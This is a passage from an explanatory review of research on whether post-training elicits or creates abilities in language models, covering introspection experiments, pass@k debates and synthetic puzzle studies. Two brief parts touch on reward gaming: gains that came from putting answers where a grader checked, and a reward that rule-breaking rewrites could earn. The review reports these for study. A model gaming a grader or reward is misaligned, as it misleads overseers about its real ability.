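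Models can make some accurate self-reports without detecting an anomaly in their internal state. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", though it had never been trained on that question. Naphade and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate each prompt with its answer and reused the association when asked about itself. If so, this kind of introspection generalises from ordinary training, and SFT is enough to produce it. But concept injection leaves the text unchanged, so the model can't use a learned association between a prompt and an answer to detect an injection.

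### Built, connected or recalibrated?

DPO could have built a detector, connected an existing one to the answer, or changed how strong a signal must be before the model answers "yes". Using pass@k to separate elicitation from creation doesn't help here, because a base model that answers "yes" 40% of the time will "detect" almost any injection within a few attempts. Measuring the ability requires comparing how often the model answers "yes" with and without an injection, so one successful attempt isn't enough.

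A new threshold alone doesn't easily explain Gemma's results. If injections don't affect the base model's leaning towards "yes", a higher threshold should lower its rates of answering "yes" both with and without an injection, from about 40% and 42% towards zero. But the post-trained model's rates are 38% and 0%. A higher threshold could still explain this if injections raise the base model's leaning for some concepts and lower it for others, because most trials above the threshold would then be injected ones. Detection rates in the post-trained model fit this explanation, ranging from 0% for "silk" to 100% for "garlic". Average rates at a single threshold can't rule it out.

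There is good evidence that pretraining supplies a signal to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed Olmo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was, a question it would get right 11% of the time by chance.

| Checkpoint | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
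| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A linear probe could partly locate the disturbance before the model had any training, so some trace of it comes from the architecture. By the end of pretraining and mid-training, before any post-training, the model could also report the location. These results come from strong injections at the first layer, where the effect may be much like garbling the words. With injections at layer 6, the base model's accuracy was only 38%.

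The base model's success at this task is compatible with its failure at concept injection, since choosing the most disturbed of nine sentences requires only a comparison, while answering "yes" or "no" requires a threshold for what counts as disturbed. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, asked Olmo 3.1 32B both kinds of question, using random disturbances instead of concepts. The base model picked the disturbed sentence out of two more often than chance, and after SFT but before DPO, the model was right more than 95% of the time. When they asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, DPO made the model more reluctant to answer "yes" when uncertain, without reducing its sensitivity to the disturbance. For random noise, DPO therefore seems mainly to have changed the threshold.

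The training data are also evidence against a newly built detector. Macar and colleagues removed each domain from the preference pairs in turn, and the effect survived every time. Pairs from a single domain were usually enough to produce it, with scores of +7.8 for mathematics alone and +14.9 for multilingual data alone (safety data gave a doubtful +3.8). One pass through 5,000 such pairs seems unlikely to teach a model to compare its internal state with what the text would normally produce. It could more plausibly change which existing signals influence the answer.

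A model can also contain a signal that its answer doesn't reflect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion weights whether their computation had been altered, and none did better than chance. Yet in the two models whose interventions Ferrara calibrated for strength, probes recovered the alteration with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Ferrara attributes the failure to the path from the internal state to the report. This resembles the readout failures in judging who wrote a text.

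Post-training seems to suppress the ability to detect injections in models that have it. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the post-trained Gemma, detection of weaker injections rose from 11% to 64%, and false positives from 0% to 7%. They suspect that models learn to deny having internal states when they learn to refuse. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a post-trained Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3% after an injection. Adding a text on how such introspection could work raised this to 39.9%, while false positives rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The signal for "yes" was strong in the later layers but faded in the last two or three. However, the same text made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

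Lindsey's description of the Claude models is consistent with this. The base models had fairly high false-positive rates, and none detected injections better than chance. Variants with the same pretraining, but post-trained to avoid refusals, sometimes did better than the standard versions and sometimes reported many injections that had not happened. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to "eliciting" the ability, while Macar and colleagues write that it emerges from post-training. Their observations are much the same, and the choice between "eliciting" and "emerges" depends on whether a signal that the model can't yet use counts as part of the ability.

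Pretraining most likely provides a trace of the disturbance, and preference training builds much of the link between that trace and a reliable answer, including a strong default of "no". Something similar seems to happen with refusal, where post-training attaches a new response to a distinction that the base model already represents. Preference training may still have created a new mechanism, since the weak gates in the base model suggest that the link itself changed.

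Another experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests how to test this. They trained a single vector and added it to the post-trained Gemma's states on every trial, whether or not a concept had been injected. On concepts left out of the training, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points without adding false positives. Because it was the same on every trial, it carried no information about whether an injection had taken place, so the rest of the model must already have been detecting injections. The gain was narrow, since the vector made the model worse at recognising answers that someone else had written in its name. If a similar vector produced reliable detection in the base model, most of the mechanism would have existed before DPO.

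## Solving competition mathematics after reinforcement learning

Competition mathematics is a convenient test of whether post-training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, because each problem usually has one correct answer that a program can check. It is also where researchers disagree most. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions, giving each up to hundreds of attempts at every problem. With that many attempts, the base models solved more problems. This result challenged the assumption, held by many, that reinforcement learning taught language models new ways to reason, much as it had led Go programs to new strategies. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and much of the later work responds to it.

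The tests compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other groups had trained directly from them by RLVR. Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one run, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell as training went on, even while pass@1 rose.

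### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model can solve half the problems in a test, each on 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1, the score with one attempt per problem, is 10%. After reinforcement learning it can solve only 30% of the problems, but each on 80% of its attempts, so its pass@1 more than doubles to 24%. With four attempts per problem, both versions score about 30%. With more attempts the trained model stays at about 30%, while the base model reaches 34% with five and almost 50% with 64.

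Real losses can be partial. If training lowers a model's success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 0.1%, its chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts falls from 73% to 6%, but it would probably still solve it within a few thousand attempts.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' solutions already existed in the base models. Their evidence is that these solutions have low perplexity under the base models. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. But an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few improbable decisions. Suppose a solution of 6,500 tokens depends on 100 choices that the base model would make half the time, and every other token is certain. Its perplexity is about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1, yet the base model would write that exact solution about once in 10^30 attempts. It might well find another correct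 solution, but low perplexity doesn't guarantee that it would do so within a practical number of attempts.

This limit applies to reinforcement learning rather than to post-training in general. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and all left a large gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Even if the base model does set a ceiling, reinforcement learning was still far from reaching it.

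### Guesses, leaked answers and small tests

Success after hundreds of attempts may be luck. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guesser would get a given problem right within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64%. Models don't guess uniformly, but the base model usually gives more varied answers than the trained model, so it has more chances to be right by luck.

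To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out one ambiguous case) and 4 of 6. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage, though the AIME check is tiny. The same pattern in programming is stronger evidence against luck, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. But the programming comparisons started from models that had already been through some post-training.

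Leaked answers could also favour the base model. If the pretraining text contained a competition's solutions, the base model might occasionally recall them, and reinforcement learning that suppressed this recall would seem to reduce the range of problems the model can solve. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates of 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their RL training data, but they couldn't do the same for Qwen's pretraining data, which is private. Their base model scored lower on the 2022 and 2023 problems (8.9%) than on those from 2024 and 2025 (11.2%), so there is no obvious sign that it had memorised the older ones, though some years may be harder than others. Experiments with puzzles and fully known training data avoid this uncertainty.

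The tests are also small. One year's AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of ten percentage points can mean only three more problems solved. Scores vary between runs too. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly tested the same base model on 120 AIME problems, its pass@1 ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

### Evidence that reach can grow

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, who argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too heavily on mathematics. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. They kept the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. Each replacement lets the exponential factor in the formula for the best possible distribution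 apply again, so two rounds can change the probabilities as much as one round with half the β.

On some logic tasks, the starting model failed however often the researchers sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time, which counts as creation in the sense used here. This doesn't settle the dispute about mathematics, because reach grew least there and shrank on some mathematics benchmarks. The experiment also didn't begin from a base model, since the starting model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

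Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning gets no reward signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. For a group of G independent attempts, each with success probability p, the chance of at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts provide a training signal. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand does. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row probably has a success rate below 1.2% on it, so it learns least from the problems just beyond its reach.

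Their remedy has three steps, which they repeated three times. First, they had the model attempt each training problem 256 times, to sort the problems by difficulty. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 to 43 problems near or beyond its limit. Finally, they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and three benchmarks, this raised mean pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. After this training, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

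This is good evidence that post-training can help models solve problems they couldn't solve before, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, and Cai and colleagues did not test their effect without the reinforcement learning that followed. The starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, whereas the base version of the same model scored 20% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 specifically for long reasoning also scored zero. If short outputs or formatting errors lowered these scores, the models may already have been able to solve some of the problems that seemed too hard for them. The paper also gives two different first-attempt scores on MATH-500 for the same curriculum-trained model, 63.9% and 46.1%.

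Training with tools is another way RL can extend the range of questions a model can solve, because in some tasks more attempts cannot make up for a missing step, such as a second search. Zhai and colleagues therefore measured pass@(k, T), the share of questions a model answers at least once in k attempts with at most T rounds of searching in each. On the two-step questions described earlier, the curves crossed in the opposite direction to those of Yue and colleagues. The starting model was slightly ahead at one attempt (36.3% to 33.5%), the two were level at about four attempts, and the RL-trained model had the four-point lead reported earlier by 64.

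Both models stopped improving noticeably after two rounds of searches, so longer chains of searches do not explain the trained model's advantage. Its searches were slightly more varied than the starting model's, averaging 45.5 distinct sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations cut this to 14.7. The trained model's gain in reach remains uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as its five gains and one loss would occur about 22% of the time if training had made no difference. The corresponding figure for the nine-to-one split between reinforcement learning and imitation is about 2%.

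### Borrowing one token in 25

Pass@k measures whether the range of problems a model can solve has changed, but not what reinforcement learning changed in the solutions. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues investigated those changes by intervening while the base model was writing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning first, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% and changed the model's style. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", used "Wait" 5.7 times per response instead of 0.3, and wrote about twice as much.

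One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning only sharpens the model's existing preferences, making likely solutions likelier. Power sampling does this without any training, by drawing from

new probability(y | x) ∝ base probability(y | x)^4.

The method makes a solution that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. Because the probabilities of all possible solutions can't be calculated, it repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and accepts or rejects each change according to its probability. On the easier MATH-500 problems, this raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On the AIME, it recovered no more of the gain from reinforcement learning than always choosing the model's most likely token did. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

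This counts against sharpening but not against reweighting in general. Reinforcement learning makes solutions that earn a reward more likely by multiplying their probability, whereas power sampling favours solutions that were already likely under the base model. On a hard problem, those solutions may be wrong. If a wrong solution is three times as likely as the right one, power sampling makes it 81 times as likely. This may be why power sampling helped only on easier problems.

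The most informative intervention combined the base and trained models into a hybrid. At each step, if both models agreed on the most likely next token, the base model sampled the token as usual, and if they disagreed, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% interval 77% to 109%).

| What the researchers did to the base model | One attempt | 16 attempts |
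|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Made it open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus its own top token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Used the trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Forced "Wait" when it began a new heading after a formula | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Starting the response with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Without it, the base model opened in many different ways, sometimes calculating immediately and sometimes continuing the prompt's template. The word seems to prompt a more careful kind of response that the base model could already write, which makes this a clear case of elicitation. Replacing later tokens with the trained model's choices added another 5.2 points. Most of that came from the particular tokens chosen, since using the base model's most likely token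 at the same places added only 1.5 points.

These later choices were hard to imitate with rules. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved openings, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places made it perform much worse. A separate rule forced the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. This lowered pass@1 to 6.25%, and every response with six or more insertions was wrong. The trained model's "Wait" may be useful only where there is something to check, and a fixed rule can't recognise such places.

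With more attempts, the hybrid did better than the trained model:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The base model's score matches the RL-trained model's only at 256 attempts, so this experiment supports the view that the trained model's advantage disappears but doesn't show that the base model pulls ahead. The hybrid leads the trained model by 6.1 points (interval 0.8 to 11.0), but its lead over the base model might be chance. Using the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar. But only final answers were graded, and the hybrid's answers were more varied than the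 trained model's, so lucky guesses may account for some of the hybrid's lead.

### What a few changed tokens can prove

The 4% figure makes the effect of reinforcement learning look smaller than it is. A hybrid response averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 of them, and each one changed the text from which the base model continued. The trained model also had to read the whole response to determine where the two models disagreed. With this help, the base model might reach a correct answer without being able to solve the problem alone.

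The experiment does show that the base model can write the other 96%. Once the trained model had chosen an approach, the base model did most of the algebra and arithmetic almost as accurately as the trained model. Reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. It more probably improved a limited number of decisions about how to proceed.

The base model might not be able to make those decisions by itself. It assigns some probability to each borrowed token, but a whole series of them may be too improbable to appear in practice. Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model. The tokens also don't show how the trained model chose them. It might use a circuit already in the base model, or a new one that affects few words.

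### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for those choices inside the models. They studied nine "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before answering, and tried to reproduce each one's performance with components found in its base model.

They first sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. To do so, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes internal states using a short list of features, on the model's average state during each sentence. For each type they then trained a vector which, when added to the base model's internal states, made it more likely to continue as the thinking model would. The resulting hybrid works as follows:

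1. The base model and the thinking model each predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the type of reasoning from the thinking model's state.
4. The hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's state, and the base model writes the token.

The thinking model determines only when to intervene, which type of reasoning to encourage and, through a small additional network, how strongly to encourage it. Unlike in the token-replacement experiment, it supplies none of the words.

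For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap between base and thinking model on three mathematics benchmarks. For four distilled models, the published figures average about 8%. The paper's summary gives 11%, which matches the average when QwQ-32B, a model trained by both methods, is included. The clearest comparison, shown here on MATH-500, is between three thinking models built on the same 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base.

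| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation changes the reasoning itself. Several controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. In the two RL-trained pairs used for these checks, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but choosing the type of reasoning at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. The claim about distillation is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that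 distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve.

The evidence does not fully support the title, though. On the two harder benchmarks, the hybrids for the two largest RL-trained models recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap, so a large part of what those models gained remains unexplained. The vectors were also trained on the thinking model's words, so they are not purely parts of the base model, although there are so few that they can hardly contain solutions. Low recovery is even harder to interpret because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, it could mean that distillation built new mechanisms or that their method could not find vectors for existing ones. Recovery from distilled models rose with size, from about zero in the two smallest to nearly 20% in the largest. The researchers suggest that larger base models already contain more of the teacher's methods.

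### Emergent heads and shifted features

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) reach a conclusion that sounds quite different: post-training produces new attention heads for reasoning. They estimated which connections between components mattered for competition problems before and after post-training, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the post-trained model's circuit.

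Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written reasoning produced many such heads. About half appeared within 100 steps, and most remained until the end. GRPO produced far fewer. These came and went during training, and their number rose and fell with the reward. This contrast fits Venhoff and colleagues' account, in which imitation adds more mechanisms and reinforcement learning adjusts existing ones. The contrast was less clear in Llama 3.2 1B, where GRPO also produced many heads after 500 steps.

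Every head exists from the start of pretraining, so "emergent" is a misleading word for heads that only later passed a threshold of importance. The researchers also used different texts to find the two circuits, typical base-model answers for one and typical reasoning-model answers for the other, so some heads may reflect style. In one test, they halved the output of a group of GRPO's emergent heads in the original model, before any reinforcement learning. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its MATH score rose from 56% to 63%, so these heads were already active in the base model.

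Park and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether the heads cause better reasoning. In a distilled model of 1.5 billion weights, switching off several emergent heads lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-weight version, the same intervention raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Switching off about ten heads that emerged during SFT drove scores close to zero, but so did switching off heads for trivia questions in the small distilled model, so the collapse may show only that the intervention broke the model. Their evidence that the two kinds of training change different numbers of heads is therefore stronger than their evidence that either creates a reasoning circuit.

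In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues avoided the problem of thresholds by following the same features throughout training. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the combined internal states of a model and all its RL checkpoints, so each feature corresponds to the same direction at every checkpoint and they could compare its strength over time. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

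Over 600 training steps, most of the change occurred in about ten features, and the change was largest near the end of the network. Features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps grew stronger, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. To measure the effect on performance, the researchers graded each answer in two ways. Strict grading, like the reward, required the correct answer inside a particular marker, while lenient grading accepted it anywhere.

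| Model | Strict | Lenient | Used the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but most of the gain came from putting answers where the grader checked for them. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model had the same effect without reinforcement learning. In any comparison where the base model often leaves its answer unformatted, a similar problem could make the improvement in pass@1 look more like better reasoning than it is.

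Lenient accuracy rose more when Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps without letting the learning rate decay. It reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that experiment. About 86% of the growth in features happened in the first 50 steps of the original run, so formatting changed first and reasoning improved slowly afterwards. The size of the later gain is uncertain because the intervals published for the shorter run imply a test of about 120 problems, which would make eleven points about 13 problems.

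Better reasoning was also harder to reproduce in the starting model than better formatting. The trained model needed a small set of features for arithmetic. Suppressing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while suppressing a set of formatting features barely changed it. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added in that comparison. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but gradually faded in the starting model. Reinforcement learning may have changed how the model sustains a computation, which adding a constant vector can't reproduce.

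Even so, that doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new abilities. A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed when always choosing its most likely token, but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, so by the definition used here, reinforcement learning had elicited those solutions. Since GSM8K contains grade-school problems, the result is little evidence about problems at the edge of what a model can do.

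### From small models to the frontier

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of at most 32 billion weights, often trained for only a few hundred steps on mathematics alone. Such runs achieve only a small part of what post-training can. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B-Base from about 20% to 26.7% on AIME 2024. Park and colleagues measured 80% for the publicly released Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on. The gap between these results doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because the two tests allowed responses of different lengths and Qwen's developers trained the released model partly on the outputs of larger models. Still, a mechanism that explains the small gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may not explain the released model's much higher score.

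The companies behind the leading models disclose little about how much reinforcement learning they use, but the figures they released in 2025 suggest that the amount is increasing. DeepSeek said that the post-training that turned its V3 base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the pretraining total. At the end of the year, its report on V3.2 gave a post-training budget equal to more than 10% of the pretraining budget. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing power as pretraining. These disclosures are not detailed enough to compare closely, and all are now at least a year old.

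More training could change the conclusion. Reinforcement learning depends on rare successes, and a run with more attempts produces more of them. As the model learns to solve some problems reliably, slightly harder ones may come within reach, as happened with the longer arithmetic problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Short experiments would mostly show training eliciting existing abilities, even if longer training eventually created new ones.

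But scale alone doesn't guarantee this. Yue and colleagues saw reach shrink as training continued, and a model that has settled on a few approaches may stop producing the rare solutions it could learn from. Much probably depends on whether developers keep supplying problems that the model solves occasionally and preserve enough variety in its attempts. Leading developers also combine methods, for example by fine-tuning a new model on an earlier model's best solutions before more reinforcement learning. The new model may then learn by imitation what the earlier one found through reward, and comparing the new model's base and final versions could not separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning.

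## Rewriting puzzles and chess, where all the training data is known

A model pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text may have seen almost anything, so nobody can be sure that a solution it writes after reinforcement learning is new to it. Several research groups have avoided this problem by training models in small artificial settings, where they wrote or chose every training example. They know which steps the model had seen before reinforcement learning and can check every step it writes afterwards.

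### Contracting "bae" to "a"

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a letter-rewriting game for *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more strings, and each string can contract back into its letter. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc", which becomes "a". Each of these steps is a primitive contraction. Going straight from "bae" to "a" is a macro contraction, which combines several primitive ones. A parallel contraction makes independent changes in one step. If "dff" contracts to "b", then "dffae" can become "bc" in one step. The researchers call any other rewrite spurious because it breaks the rules.

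They pretrained a small transformer (roughly 40 million weights, judging by its dimensions) on random sequences of expansions and contractions. Every step applied exactly one rule, so the pretraining data contained no macro or parallel contractions.

For post-training, the researchers expanded a single letter many times and had the model contract the result back to that letter. The reward was 1 if the steps had the right format, followed on from one another and ended in the right letter. It did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules, so the model could also earn it by breaking them.

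Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens, and a problem's difficulty depends on this limit. At difficulty 1, a solution made only of primitive contractions fits within the limit. Each further level makes that solution one step longer. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the test used 1 to 5. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems: ten of the 16 at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. Raising the number of attempts from 64 to 1,024 added only five solved problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

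This counts as creation under the definition used here, but only if the budget includes the token limit. The harder problems follow the same rules but are longer, so with 500 tokens the pretrained model might have solved some of them by primitive steps. However, it also failed six problems whose primitive solutions fit within the limit, so length was not its only difficulty. Regardless of the limit, the macro contractions were a kind of step that the pretraining data did not contain.

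Macro and parallel contractions took a long time to appear. Early in training, successful attempts consisted mostly of primitive contractions, and the model was getting better at those. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive ones by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later. The model discovered new macro rules fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macro contractions in its attempts reused rules from earlier checkpoints. Someone who had stopped the run at iteration 4,000 would have concluded that reinforcement learning only strengthens existing steps. Training steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable, but this is a reason to be cautious about mathematics experiments that ran for only a few hundred steps.

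### Learning from failures

The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples attempts in the same way, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. Rejection fine-tuning explored many rewrites that were absent from pretraining, but most of them were spurious.

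An attempt can succeed despite containing a spurious step, and imitation copies the whole attempt. GRPO also uses the failures. Take any feature of an attempt, such as a particular rewrite. In a group of G attempts, n succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up GRPO's scores for all the attempts that contain the feature gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

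The first factor is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so GRPO makes the feature more likely if it is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a spurious rewrite appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. The bracket is 1/2 − 5/6, or −1/3, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two successes, so the model learns to imitate the rewrite that appears in one of them.

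This calculation leaves out some details of the algorithm. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and tiny weight changes, both methods would push the model in the same direction. The advantage of using failures therefore comes from learning from a few attempts at a time, here four per problem. GRPO also scores successes higher when they are rarer. One success in four attempts scores 1.73, while three successes score 0.58 each. Rejection fine-tuning treats all successes alike, which may explain part of its disadvantage on hard problems.

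### What pretraining had to supply

The program that generated the pretraining data had a setting for how strongly it favoured contractions. For a word that allowed three expansions and one contraction, it chose the contraction 25% of the time at a setting of 1 and 57% of the time at the default of 4. During reinforcement learning, models pretrained at higher settings developed macro and parallel contractions earlier and in greater numbers, while models pretrained at low settings never developed them reliably.

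A higher setting makes contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers generated data with about as many contractions as at a setting of 2, but fewer in a row. The model pretrained on this data developed much like the one pretrained at a setting of 1. The model therefore had to be trained on contractions in sequence, not just on many of them. This supports the advice in *Physics of Language Models* to include simple multi-step examples early in pretraining.

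In the letter game, every macro is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised "bae → a" as one more rule. To test whether it could learn a general operation, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time, with made-up tokens standing for gates such as AND and XOR. Reinforcement learning then limited it to 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits for which the step-by-step method fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. The four harder groups had 40 circuits each, and after reinforcement learning the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Every solution used at least one macro, and every step was valid.

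The table shows which macros the model learned. None of them had appeared in fine-tuning, and X and Y can stand for any expression.

| Macro | Needed during reinforcement learning | Circuits where the model used it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

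The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had learned more than fixed strings. In the first three macros, the expression in brackets is always true or always false, and the model can drop it. The model never used the fourth macro, which depends on a different idea. Reinforcement learning thus extended an operation to a closely related one but did not produce one of a different kind.

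The circuit test lacks the main advantage of an artificial world, because Qwen3-4B had almost certainly seen Boolean algebra in pretraining. The made-up tokens hide the gates' names, but if the model works out what the tokens mean, it may still use what it learned in pretraining.

### Composing known functions

A similar doubt applies to an earlier claim by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions on strings, with meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses a string, so applying the first and then the second turns "tiheass" into "saehit". After the model had learned each function separately, they hid the definitions and trained it further on single functions or on pairs. They then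 tested it on combinations left out of this further training.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
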